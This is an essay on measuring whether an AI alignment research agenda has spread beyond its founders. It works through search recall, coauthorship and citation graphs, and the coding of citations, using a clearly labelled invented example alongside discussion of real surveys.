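# Measuring whether an AI alignment agenda has spread beyond its originators

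## What independent uptake means and what publications can show of it

An alignment agenda is a line of research, with its own problem, methods and vocabulary, that aims to make AI systems do what people intend. In debate, researchers set AI systems to argue against each other, on the theory that true claims are ultimately easier to argue for than false ones. Researchers working on the learning-theoretic agenda seek a mathematical theory of agents that would define what it means for a human and an AI to be aligned. Both agendas appear in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a yearly survey of the field by Arb Research. Its compilers sorted their material into about seventy agendas, but they admit on their *Methodology* page that "agenda" is a loose unit. The work in an agenda may be linked by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators".

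That last criterion would make it impossible to measure spread, because if an agenda is whatever a certain group of people does, nobody outside the group can ever take it up. The agenda therefore has to be defined by its content.

The founding authors are the people whom the measurer names as the agenda's originators, usually those who wrote its first papers or posts. The measurer must name them before counting, because someone who has already seen the results can change the answer by adding a productive early colleague to the list or leaving one off.

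Independent uptake is work on the agenda by people who neither write with the founding authors nor depend on them for direction. It includes serious attempts by such people to refute the agenda's main theorem. Author lists show who wrote with whom, but dependence is harder to check because mentoring and comments on drafts or talks mostly leave no trace in those lists. *Communities and Patterns of Scientific collaboration* (2010) acknowledges this gap in coauthorship data generally.

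Outside researchers matter for checking results as well as for growth. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. With ten papers, the 95% confidence interval for the share citing such a check runs from 0 to 27.8%, and Navaie did the coding alone. The test is also strict, since a paper can hardly cite a replication done after it appears. Finding those replications requires looking at who works on the subject later.

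### What a rising paper count can mean

Independent uptake means that people other than an agenda's founders and their colleagues and students are working on it. A yearly increase in papers on the agenda could also come from the founders writing more, their colleagues and students joining them, or outsiders citing the idea in work about something else.

Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, estimated that about half of a scientific literature comes from roughly the square root of the number of its authors, which for sixty authors would be about eight people. Heavy output from a few founders is therefore normal and not a bad sign in itself, but it is not evidence that anyone else has joined.

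When the founders' colleagues and students join, the numbers of authors and papers both rise, but this growth overstates the agenda's spread because the founders may still choose the problems and judge the answers. A student who leaves and starts a group elsewhere is harder to classify. Her papers list a new institution and no founder as coauthor, yet the founders trained her and may still advise her. No single count can show whether her work is independent, which is the main reason for using several measures.

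Outsiders can cite a work many times without anyone continuing the research. Scharnhorst and Garfield (2010), in *Tracing scientific influence*, counted 741 citations up to June 2009 to a 1968 paper by the sociologist Robert K. Merton on why famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for the same contribution. The citing papers appeared in many journals, and the idea reached readers in mathematics and physics. The total shows that the idea spread, but not how many of the 741 papers used it, because a background mention that one could delete without changing the paper counts as much as a long test of the idea. Citation counts can also understate influence. As Scharnhorst and Garfield observe, a well-known result may pass into textbooks or live on as the name of an effect, and researchers then use it without citing anyone.

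An engaged paper is one that uses, tests, extends or argues against the agenda's content. We need this term to distinguish outsiders who work on the agenda from those who only cite it. The corpus is the set of papers used to compute the measures.

Part of a rise may also be unrelated to the agenda. The *Shallow review* held about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. On the *Methodology* page, the compilers attribute the increase to searching harder and to growth in the field. They estimate that the field grew around 20% a year, which would have taken 300 links to 360. Most of the other 440 presumably came from the harder search.

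### The records and the two graphs

The basic record is the paper, with its authors, date and list of references. AI researchers post most of their preprints, which are papers put online without waiting for peer review, on the open repository arXiv. Some alignment work comes out first, or only, as posts on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Affiliation data are the institutions each author names on a paper.

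No database holds all of this in well-organized form. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how much AI safety and AI ethics researchers collaborate, starting from 102,329 papers at twelve conference venues. For most of those venues they relied on DBLP, a computer-science index that has no abstracts, so they had to fetch abstracts from three other services. They left out preprints, partly because preprints skip peer review and partly because a paper that later appears at a conference would count twice. They also saw no practical way to search all of arXiv except by following links between papers, which they feared would distort the sample.

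Requiring peer review is too strict for a single agenda, since much of its work may exist only as preprints or posts. Double counting is easy to fix by merging versions of the same work. The bias from following links is more serious, because a search that starts from the founders and moves outward through their coauthors will find the people near them and miss the distant ones, whom a test of independent uptake needs to include.

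Author names can also cause errors. Scharnhorst and Garfield list common names, differing transcriptions of non-English names, and changes of name as problems. Mistaking two people with the same name for one person can create a false link between unconnected groups, and counting one person with two names as two people can hide a real link. In a corpus of a few dozen papers, a single such error can change the result, so authors' identities are worth checking by hand.

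We can build two graphs from these records. A graph is a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) between some of them.

In the coauthorship graph, each node is a person, and an undirected edge joins two people who have written at least one paper together. A paper with *n* authors contributes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 edges, so three authors give 3 and twenty give 190. *Communities, Knowledge Creation, and Information Diffusion* (Lambiotte and Panzarasa, 2009) builds such a graph from ten years of preprints in condensed-matter physics, with 40,421 scientists and 175,693 edges, or an average of between eight and nine coauthors per scientist. It takes an edge to mean that two people know each other and have pooled their expertise, at least in relatively small collaborations. This assumption gets weaker as author lists get longer, and large AI laboratories sometimes put dozens of names on a paper.

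In the citation graph, each node is a paper, and an edge runs from the citing paper to the cited one. Nearly every edge therefore points from a newer paper to an older one. A paper's in-degree, the number of edges pointing to it, is its citation count. Scharnhorst and Garfield built their graph starting from a single paper, Merton's, and one can do the same from an agenda's founding paper.

Roytburg and Miller used coauthorship rather than citations, which they consider a noisy and imperfect sign of how readers received a work. That suits their question of who collaborates with whom, but measuring uptake requires both the coauthorship and citation graphs. Crane (1989), in *How Scientists Communicate*, recalled that she and other sociologists of science began in the 1960s by asking whether scientists formed real social groups or only read each other's work without personal contact. Coauthorship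 is evidence of contact, and citation is evidence of reading. The clearest case of independent uptake in these graphs is an engaged paper that cites the founding paper and whose authors have no chain of coauthors leading back to the founders.

The coauthorship graph also helps in interpreting a citation count, which is weaker evidence of independent uptake if many of the citations come from the founders' coauthors and collaborators. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (2026) credits the researcher John Ioannidis with a wider notion of self-citation that includes citations from these groups.

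Roytburg and Miller dropped every author with only one paper in their data, which left 4,564 of 20,690, because the network was otherwise too sparse to analyse. Doing the same for a young agenda would remove much of the uptake we want to detect, because the authors with one paper are the newcomers.

### Invisible colleges

Sociologists use the term "invisible colleges" for the informal groups through which research ideas travel. The phrase appears to go back to a circle that met around 1660 and became the Royal Society of London, according to *Finding Scientific Communities In Citation Graphs* (2020). In Price's modern sense, members send each other drafts, visit each other's institutions and hear of results before publication. Price found that papers at the research front clump together by citation, and that a typical clump is the work of about 100 authors, give or take a factor of two.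 Crane, who used the term as the title of her 1972 book, defined an invisible college as the subset of people working in an area who are joined by communication with one another. Harvey (2012) reproduces her definition in *Social Research Glossary*.

In one well-studied case, publications missed nearly all of this traffic. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built or were building a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian laboratory had announced in 1970. Papers citing the original article appeared steadily, at about thirteen a quarter, but nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone. The laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and taking on people who already knew how to build it. When Collins searched for papers citing the original work, to check his list of seven laboratories, he found only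 one of them.

People can be in contact without having coauthored a paper, so a measure of an alignment agenda's spread built on author lists will tend to overstate how independent the published work is. Such a measure will also miss some people who have taken up the agenda, because publications come late or never. Contact alone does not rule out uptake. One of the British laboratories learned from North America and then perfected a distinctive design of its own, which is uptake by any reasonable standard. The laser case may carry over less well to mathematics or software, where a reader can check a proof or run the code. Collins thought that the point held for theoretical work too, but his evidence comes from experimenters.

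### An invented example

The following example is invented, and its numbers stay the same throughout. Three founders at laboratory A publish a paper on their agenda that 400 papers cite. Forty later papers, published over four years, engage with the agenda, so at least 360 of the 400 citing papers only mention it.

| Year (invented data) | Engaged papers | With a founding author | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
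| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 20 |

Sixty people wrote the forty papers. Each paper has one lead institution and each author belongs to one institution, though real data are less tidy.

| Lead institution (invented data) | Engaged papers | Authors | Coauthorship link to the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, all with a founder | 24, including the 3 founders | The founders' own laboratory |
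| B | 8 | 12 | B's leader used to write with the founders |
| C | 4 | 8 | C's authors have written with B's leader |
| D | 4 | 8 | None |
| E | 2 | 4 | None |
| F | 2 | 4 | None |
| Total | 40 | 60 | |

D, E and F have no coauthorship link to anyone outside their own group.

The yearly count quadruples, from 4 to 16. At 20% a year, the rate the *Shallow review* gives for the whole field, it would have reached only about 7, so this agenda is growing faster than the field. It is less clear who accounts for the growth. The founders' own output rises and then falls back to where it began. B appears to be an outside group, but its leader once worked with the founders, so it is debatable whether its eight papers count as independent uptake. C's only link to the founders is through that same person.

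### The order of the steps

Each step uses only what the previous step kept, so an early mistake affects every later result. A group missed when the papers are gathered stays missing, and 360 passing mentions, if they weren't filtered out, would far outnumber the 40 papers that engage with the agenda.

1. Gather the papers. Which papers may belong to the agenda at all?
2. Set aside passing mentions. Which of the gathered papers are engaged?
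3. Compute the founder-free share, the fraction of engaged papers with no founding author. How much of the work appears without a founder's name on it?
4. Count institutions and research groups. In how many separate places does the work go on?
5. Measure coauthorship distance, the fewest coauthorship links between a paper's authors and any founding author. How close to the founders are the people who do the work?
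6. Trace the citations. Do they come from the founders' circle or from outside it, and which papers form groups by citing one another?
7. Follow the passage from forum posts to arXiv papers. Has work that began on a forum reached the wider research literature?
8. Apply the measures to two real agendas, debate and infra-Bayesianism (a part of the learning-theoretic agenda). Do they still give a clear answer when the data are untidy?

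## Gathering the papers that may belong to an agenda

The search should gather every paper that might belong to the agenda, even though many will turn out not to. Ruling out an irrelevant paper only takes some reading time, but a paper the search misses never gets assessed. The papers most easily missed tend to come from people far from the founders, who use different terms and publish in different places, so a careless search can make an agenda look more confined to its founders than it is.

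### Recall, precision and false positives

Recall is the fraction of the relevant papers that a search returns. Precision is the fraction of the returned papers that are relevant. The false-positive rate is the fraction of the irrelevant papers that the search returns. In the invented example, a search for papers that cite the founding paper returns 400 candidates. If all 40 engaged papers are among them, the search has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 10%.

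Precision depends on how rare the relevant papers are as well as on the quality of the filter. If a fraction *p* of the papers in a database are relevant, and the filter has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If a database held 100,000 papers, forty of them relevant, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would find 36 of the relevant papers and let in about 1,000 irrelevant ones. Only about one result in 29 would be relevant, a precision of 3.5%, even though most people would call this a good filter. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, the filter could let in only about one in every 2,800 irrelevant papers.

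Precision is easy to estimate by reading a sample of the results. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on papers the search did not return, and studies sometimes leave it out. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, an early attempt to count the field's papers, adjusted their queries in the Scopus database until about 90% of a sample of results were on topic, but they gave no figure for recall. Adding conditions to a query can raise precision while excluding relevant papers. Their query for value alignment, for example, required the word "ethics", which a technical paper on learning human preferences may never use. They also left out verifiability because they could not find a query that gave clean results, so their charts don't show how much work there was on it.

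### The filter of Roytburg and Miller

Roytburg and Miller filtered their 102,329 conference papers in two stages. They first compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields, and two graduate researchers reviewed the list. At least one keyword matched in 11,831 papers. They then gave the titles and abstracts of these papers, eight papers at a time, to Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked whether each paper's main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. This second stage left 6,442 papers.

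They tested the keywords on 225 hand-labelled papers: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 on neither. The safety keywords matched 90.67% of the safety papers, and the ethics keywords matched 80% of the ethics papers. The false-positive rates were 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics, so they added the language model.

The recall figures are probably too high. The safety and ethics papers in the test came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords, and surveys tend to cite papers that share their vocabulary. Recall is likely to be lower for papers that no survey mentions.

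The false-positive rates, however, are too high to describe real conferences. The unrelated test papers came from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. If the safety keywords let in 41.3% of such papers, they would have let in around 6,000 of the 15,407 NeurIPS papers, but both keyword lists together let in only 1,970. The denominator, which Roytburg and Miller do not state, may explain part of the discrepancy. Both 31 out of 75 and 62 out of 150 give 41.3%. If the denominator is 150, it includes the 75 ethics papers, and many of the "false positives" may be ethics papers that also matched a safety keyword. Such matches would do little harm in a study of both fields.

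The full corpus gives a better estimate of the false-positive rate. If the language model classified every paper correctly and the keywords matched every relevant paper, then 5,389 of the 95,887 irrelevant papers also matched, a rate of 5.6%. Even at that rate, nearly half of the matching papers were irrelevant, because only about 6% of the conference papers were on either topic.

The language model's rejections varied a great deal by venue:

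| Venue | All papers | After keywords | After language model | Share of keyword matches kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIES (AI ethics) | 583 | 560 | 535 | 96% |
| FAccT (fairness and accountability) | 890 | 843 | 814 | 97% |
| ACL Anthology (language processing) | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 35% |
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 53% |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 98% |
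| All venues, including three not shown | 102,329 | 11,831 | 6,442 | 54% |

At the two ethics conferences nearly every paper was relevant, so the keywords had little chance to go wrong. In the ACL Anthology relevant papers were rare, and about two in three keyword matches were false. ICLR does not fit this pattern, and it is not obvious why. (The keyword counts for the eight venues add up to 11,746, which is 85 short of the stated total.)

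Roytburg and Miller checked the language model by having two annotators label 120 of its decisions. They report a Cohen's kappa of .925, with agreement on 111 examples. But 111 divided by 120 is .925, so this number is the raw agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. If *a* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

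Suppose each annotator accepted 60% of the papers, which is roughly the language model's average rate at the kinds of venue sampled. Two people accepting papers at random at that rate would both accept 36% and both reject 16%, so they would agree 52% of the time. Kappa would then be (.925 − .52) / .48, or about .84. That is still high, so the mislabelled statistic doesn't undermine the filter.

The difference between raw agreement and kappa matters more for a single agenda. In the invented example, only 10% of the 400 citing papers are engaged. Two people who each accepted a random 10% of them would agree 82% of the time, so a raw agreement of 92.5% would give a kappa of only .58.

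All 120 papers had already matched a keyword, so this check also could not reveal relevant papers that the keywords had missed.

### Choosing the words

A search for an agenda's papers starts with its name, which is often an ordinary word or a technical term in another field. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* searched arXiv for "alignment" and had to remove papers on sequence indexing, where aligning means matching up strings such as stretches of DNA. "Debate" is even harder to search for, since people write about debates on every subject. The keyword list that Roytburg and Miller print includes "scalable oversight", the wider family of methods to which debate belongs, but not "debate". Their filter therefore misses a paper on debate unless its title or abstract contains another phrase on the list.

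The usual remedy is to require a second search term, such as "AI safety" or "scalable oversight" alongside "debate". This improves precision, but the second term usually comes from the safety community's vocabulary, which a group testing debate as a way to get more accurate answers may not use. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, which the *Shallow review* lists under debate, has no such term in its title.

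Agendas' names also change. Juric and colleagues needed four terms to search for reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted: "reward hacking", "wireheading", "reward tampering" and "reward gaming". The 2023 edition of the *Shallow review* has an entry for "prosaic alignment", described as nudging base models by optimising their output, and the 2025 edition gives almost the same description to "iterative alignment". Anyone who searched both editions for only one of these names would see an agenda appear or vanish when only its label had changed. A compiler of the 2023 edition, who signs as Gavin, complained that the field had no common knowledge of which agendas people had abandoned or renamed. Academics may use yet another word. The 2025 compilers mention "steerability" as a competing term and added it to their arXiv search.

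If the founders coined the search term, the search will tend to over-represent their papers. Their colleagues and students learn the term from them and use it in abstracts, while outsiders may describe the same idea in their own words. In the invented example, suppose a keyword search finds all twenty papers with a founding author but only ten of the twenty without one. Its recall is a respectable 75%, thirty papers out of forty, but only a third of the papers it found have no founding author, when the true share is half.

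Some evidence suggests that this problem is smaller than it looks. In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) identified the phrases that physicists use to refer to particular discoveries. For 78.8% of 880 foundational papers, the phrase did not appear in the paper's own title or abstract. So the wider community usually names a discovery after the fact, and a search for the common name need not favour the discoverers. I would not rely heavily on this result for alignment agendas, because the physics papers reported successful discoveries with established names, while a young agenda may have only the name its founders gave it. Debate, for example, was named in the title of its founding paper in 2018.

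### Following citations

Searching for papers that cite the founding paper avoids most of these problems with words, but it misses papers that use an idea without citing its source. Meng and colleagues call these missing references hidden citations. They looked for phrases that almost always point to one discovery, then counted papers that used the phrase but cited none of the discovery's founding papers. Their rough estimate for individual papers was 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one. Fewer than half of the papers that named "AdS/CFT", a proposed link between theories of gravity and quantum field theory, cited either of its two founding papers. They also found hidden citations in computer science, even for a fairly recent topic such as deep reinforcement learning.

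A citation search probably misses fewer papers when an agenda is young. Meng and colleagues found that the more often papers mentioned a discovery, the less likely each was to cite it (a correlation of −0.61). Authors writing about a little-known idea have more reason to say where it came from.

Many of the missing papers are also only one citation further from the founding paper, often because they cite a review, a book or a later application that cites it. For most of the topics that Meng and colleagues examined in detail, around 60% of hidden citations came from papers that cited another paper citing the founding one. This is a good reason to use snowballing, in which the searcher starts from known papers, looks through their reference lists and the papers that cite them, adds the relevant ones and repeats.

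Snowballing quickly increases the number of papers to check. If each of the 400 citing papers in the invented example had ten citations of its own, a second round would add up to 4,000 candidates. One way to limit this is to keep a second-round paper only if its text names the agenda. The search should cover the full text, because a search of titles and abstracts would miss most uncredited use. Meng and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of it occurs in the main text of papers.

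Some papers cite the founding paper but never name the idea, so a keyword search misses them. Meng and colleagues found this to be extremely rare for concepts but more common for datasets and software. If an agenda's founders released a benchmark or a code library, a citation search may be the only way to find some of its users.

Following coauthors instead of citations is a mistake here. In the invented example, a coauthor search would find the 32 papers from laboratories A, B and C and miss all eight from D, E and F. Its recall would be 80%, but the eight missed papers are the clearest cases of independent uptake.

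### What conference proceedings leave out

Roytburg and Miller's corpus excludes preprints and includes workshop papers only if they appeared in the conference proceedings. Many workshops publish no proceedings. These exclusions may matter little for a large, established field, where most important work eventually reaches a conference, but a young agenda can lose much more of its work. Juric and colleagues noted in 2020 that much interesting work on AI safety appeared only as preprints or in blogs and their comments.

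Publication delay alone can change the result. The paper by Roytburg and Miller was available as a preprint in 2025 but appeared in conference proceedings only in July 2026. Suppose a similar delay removes the fourth year from the invented example, and with it 16 papers, 12 of which have no founding author. Of the 24 papers that remain, eight have no founding author, so the share of papers without one falls from half to a third. The delay lowers this share whenever outsiders arrive late, which they usually do because they have to hear of the agenda first.

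Someone with a corpus of forty papers can include preprints and merge the duplicate versions by hand in an afternoon. That would not have been practical for Roytburg and Miller, who had to cover two whole fields.

### Using a language model to sort candidates

A language model can read every abstract in a database, so researchers don't have to guess the right keywords. But when only one paper in 2,500 is relevant, even a model that wrongly accepts just 1% of irrelevant abstracts will return mostly irrelevant ones.

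The prompt's exclusion rules also need care. Roytburg and Miller told their model to exclude papers that merely applied AI to another domain, and datasets or surveys that made no new contribution to safety or ethics. Those rules made sense for their purpose, but outsiders may well take up an agenda by trying its method on a problem in their own field, and a similar rule would remove their papers from the corpus.

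The *Shallow review* used a language model to screen more than 3,000 links and found that the model made "systematic omissions". It ended up relying on a manual check of a loosely filtered list.

Reading a sample of the rejected papers helps, but it can miss many relevant ones. If a reader checks 200 rejects at random and finds nothing relevant, the 95% upper limit on the share of relevant rejects is about 1.5%. Among 10,000 rejects, as many as 150 could still be relevant, which is several times the size of the whole agenda in the invented example. A model is more useful for ranking candidates, so that people read the most likely ones first, than for deciding which ones nobody will read.

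### Expert lists

Experts know the field, so their lists contain papers that no query would find. The *Shallow review* is probably the most useful of these for alignment. Its newest edition covers the year to 30 November 2025 and, for most agendas, lists some of the people working on them.

It is a limited measure of spread because of how the compilers collected the work. For the 2025 edition, they took every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract. They added all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers, posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, and several people's collections of links. For most of the agendas that seemed inactive or had no public output that year, they also asked people involved whether any work was missing. All of these methods work best for finding people the safety community already knows. They could easily miss an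 outsider who doesn't use the three search phrases in a title or abstract, isn't among the 120 researchers and doesn't post on the forums.

The 2023 edition was even more selective. It included an agenda only if Gavin had heard of it and at least one person had worked on it recently. He did not seek out work by "ordinary labs and academics who don't frame their work as alignment", though he thought there was a notable amount of it. These labs and academics may be the most relevant ones for a study of independent uptake.

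The compilers made the reviews to help people find their way around the field. They spent only about two hours on each entry in 2025, and they warn that leaving out a paper or researcher is not strong evidence against its relevance. They also file some papers on one agenda under another. For example, *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* appears under weak-to-strong generalization, which studies how to use weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Anyone collecting papers on debate should therefore search the whole document.

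Entries need checking too. A commenter from the company AE Studio reported that the 2025 edition listed three titles as its outputs that did not exist, although the links led to real work under other names. A listed critique of that work did not seem to exist, and its link led nowhere.

Being on such a list is a good reason to consider a paper, but being left off is very weak evidence that the paper is irrelevant. Trends across editions reflect the compilers' effort more than they reflect any agenda.

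### A procedure

The best way to check recall is to run two searches that are likely to miss papers for different reasons, and see how much their results overlap. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If one search finds *n*₁ relevant papers, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* papers are in both, then the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*, and the recall of the first search is about *m*/*n*₂.

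The estimate assumes that a paper found by one route is no more likely to be found by the other. In the invented example, suppose the keyword search found 30 engaged papers, an expert list contains 24, and 22 are in both. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 22, or about 33. The two routes together have found 32 papers, so the search looks almost complete. But there are 40, and the missing eight are from D, E and F, who use different words and whom the experts have never met. Both routes missed these papers largely because the groups are far from the founders.

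Keywords and citations make a better pair, because an author's choice of words is at least partly independent of their choice of references. In the example, the citation search finds all forty engaged papers and the keyword search finds thirty of them, so the estimated recall of the keyword search is 75%. Separate estimates for papers with and without a founding author are useful because the overall figure can hide a difference between the two groups. Here the keyword search finds all twenty of the founders' papers but only half of the others.

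A reasonable procedure for a single agenda would be:

1. Write down the founding papers and every name the agenda has had, including names used by people outside the founders' circle.
2. Search for those names in the full text of arXiv papers, conference and workshop papers, and forum posts.
3. Without looking at the results, collect everything that cites a founding paper. Add a second round of citations, keeping only papers whose text names the agenda.
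4. Do all of this on one date, and record it. Juric and colleagues gave theirs as 26 January 2020 and printed their queries in full, so anyone can see what they searched for and when.
5. Sort the candidates, then calculate the overlap between the two searches using only the relevant papers. If the keyword search has missed many papers by outsiders, look at the words those papers use, add them to the list and search again with the same cut-off date.
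6. Compare the result with an expert list. If the list contains a relevant paper that both searches missed, find out why before adding it.
7. Publish the full list of candidates, including the rejected ones and the reason for each rejection.

Publishing the list takes little effort and lets other people catch mistakes that the measurer would miss. The commenter from AE Studio could point out the false titles because the compilers had published their entries, and researchers who find their own papers missing from a corpus have good reason to say so.

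## Telling papers that work on an agenda from papers that mention it

In the invented example, only 40 of the 400 citing papers engage with the agenda, so the citation count overstates engagement by a factor of ten. Finding those 40 means checking how each paper uses the citation.

### How many citations are slight

*Some Results on the Function and Quality of Citations* (Moravcsik and Murugesan, 1975) was an early attempt to classify citations by their function in the citing paper. By then, people had begun to use citation counts to rate scientists, institutions and countries. *Variation of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties* (Murugesan and Moravcsik, 1978) tested whether the classification was reproducible and applied it to several specialties of theoretical physics.

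A reader who classifies citations has to guess how much each one mattered to the people who wrote the paper. *Measuring academic influence* (2015) avoids this by defining a reference as influential if the citing authors say it was. Nobody is better placed to know than they are, though they can overestimate or underestimate a reference's influence.

*Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest survey of this kind. It asked 63,049 corresponding authors of papers published in 2015 about two of their paper's references each, and 9,380 of them rated 17,154 references on a five-point scale. A rating of 1 meant that the paper would have been very similar without the reference, 2 that the reference influenced a small part of the paper, such as a sentence or two in the discussion, and 5 that it motivated the entire project. Respondents gave 54% of the references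 a 1 or a 2.

Only about 15% of the people contacted finished the survey, and those who did may remember their reading more generously than the rest. The sample also isn't a random draw from all citations, because the researchers took cited papers evenly from every level of citation count. This matters because highly cited papers had more influence per citation. The chance that a reference shaped a core part of the paper, or all of it, was 6.2% if the cited work had one citation, 15.6% if it had 1,000 and 20.6% if it had 10,000. Reading off the same curve, a work with 400 citations would have had such an influence on about 14% of the papers citing it, or 56 of the 400. The invented example's 40 is therefore not far-fetched, although the survey covered fifteen fields and computer science was not one of them. (A report in Times Higher Education puts the share of slight citations above 60%,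 but it seems to describe an earlier stage of the same survey.)

In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined 522,248 papers that cite foundation models, which are large pretrained AI systems that other people can adapt, and found that citation counts had overestimated adoption by 160% over the previous five years. For every 100 papers that used or customised a model, 260 cited one, so about 62% of the citing papers did neither. The share of citing papers that use the work is probably smaller for an alignment agenda, because many foundation models are free to download and useful in any field.

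*Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 63,944 citation sentences from language-processing papers of 2025 and found that 60% were neutral mentions. The most lopsided result, on a single narrow topic, comes from *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026). It covered all 102 articles that an earlier review had found to contain the phrase "Spanish plume", which names a weather pattern that brings storms to western Europe. Only 18 discussed it in any substance, and the other 84 (82%) mentioned it in passing.

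Some of the variation in citation counts has little to do with content. In *Predicting Scientific Success Based on Coauthorship Networks*, Sarigöl, Pfitzner and colleagues (2014) used only authors' positions in the coauthorship network to predict which computer-science papers would be among the most cited 10% after five years. Their predictions were right 60% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Well-connected founders can therefore expect more citations than obscure ones for similar work.

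### A coding scheme

The scheme below is based on a paper's content rather than on how much the agenda influenced the people who wrote it, because the two can differ. A group that discovers the agenda late, runs its method as a baseline and beats it might call the influence minor, but their paper still tests the method.

| Class | Test | Engaged? |
|---|---|---|
| Passing mention | Could one delete the citation, and the words that go with it, without changing anything else in the paper? | No |
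| Comparison | Does the paper only say how its own approach differs from the agenda's or resembles it? | No |
| Use | Did the authors apply a method, theorem or other result of the agenda to get their own results? | Yes |
| Extension | Does the paper change the agenda's method or theory, or add to it? | Yes |
| Test or replication | Does the paper report evidence on whether one of the agenda's claims holds? | Yes |
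| Criticism | Does the paper give a reason, which a reader could check, for thinking a claim false or a method unworkable? | Yes |

The coder reads every citation of the agenda in a paper and classifies the paper by the most substantial one. A paper may fit several of the engaged classes, but this doesn't affect whether it goes into the corpus.

Comparison is the hardest class to justify excluding, because a table that compares five methods on six properties can take careful reading to produce. But most comparisons are much shorter, and an author can write "unlike debate, our method needs only one model" after reading an abstract. A paper that runs the agenda's method for the comparison counts as use.

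Two people should code the papers separately and then discuss their disagreements. *MUSES* (2026), a study of which earlier work shapes a researcher's next paper, had two annotators label the same 300 citations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78 for broad groups of citations and 0.72 for individual roles. Whether a paper engages with an agenda is also a broad distinction, so two careful coders might reach a kappa of about 0.78.

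### Borderline citations

A favourable citation can fall short of engagement, as one example printed by Liu and colleagues shows. A 2025 paper on merging several trained models into one cites Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Templeton and colleagues (2024), two well-known Anthropic papers on finding interpretable features inside language models. It describes this work as validating the idea that a network's internal representations are combinations of features, and adds, "This phenomenon motivates our approach". A language model classified the citation as supporting, with high confidence.

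The citation of Bricken is close to a passing mention by the deletion test. Without it, the paper would give one less reason to expect its method to work, but could still describe the method and report the results. The citation would count as use if the method merged features found with Bricken's technique. A coder can learn this only from the methods section, because introductions often cite work that the rest of the paper may not use.

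A few invented cases show where coders of papers on debate are likely to disagree:

- Three copies of a model argue over a mathematics problem and then vote, and the authors cite the founding paper on debate as their inspiration. They care about accuracy and never mention oversight. This is use, because they applied the method, but it is worth flagging as use for a different purpose.
- The authors train a speech recogniser on debate transcripts that the founders released. They used the founders' data without using anything the agenda claims about AI, so the paper is not engaged.
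- A paper on another oversight method includes debate as one of four baselines and gives it a single row in a table. This is use, however little the authors care about debate.
- A sentence states that debate "may not scale", with a citation and no argument. This is a passing mention, despite the disapproval.

### Whether criticism counts

There is a reasonable case for leaving out papers that criticise an agenda. Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, take the usual view that citations criticising a work should generally not count towards its impact. Taking up an idea ordinarily means adopting it, so it would be odd to say that an agenda is spreading if ten groups publish refutations of it and nobody builds on it. A bad idea with famous authors might also attract more refutations than a good idea with unknown ones.

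The better argument is for counting criticism, because leaving it out would make the measure depend on how the research turns out. Suppose two outside groups test the same claim with equal care, and one finds that it holds while the other finds that it fails. Both have learned the agenda's methods and judged its problem worth months of work, so it would make no sense to count only the group with the welcome result. Serious critics also provide the outside checking that Navaie looked for and did not find.

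The objection has some force when an agenda attracts only critics. The measurer can then report the number of engaged papers both with and without those coded only as criticism. The two figures will usually be close, since published criticism is scarce. Liu and colleagues classified 19% of citations as contrasting, but that category includes all competing methods and all baselines the citing authors claim to beat, so the share that argue against the cited work must be smaller.

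### What automatic classifiers can do

Most automatic methods start with the sentence that contains the citation, but that sentence can be misleading by itself. Liu and colleagues give the example of a paper on text compression that credits rival methods with "greater efficiency". This looks like praise, but the next sentence begins with "However" and describes the weakness that the paper addresses. Trišović and colleagues got their best results by giving a language model three sentences for each citation.

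The section where a citation appears is a second clue. A citation in the methods is more likely to indicate use than one in the related work, where *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) found many citations that a good account of the subject could omit. This clue is too weak to rely on alone. Trišović and colleagues tried rules such as treating every citation in an introduction as background, but preferred the language model.

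Repetition is a third sign. Authors who return to the agenda in their methods, results and discussion have probably engaged with it, though a survey can cite a work many times without engaging with it. Authors may also cite a method once, in the introduction, and then use it throughout without citing it again. Trišović and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would miss such papers.

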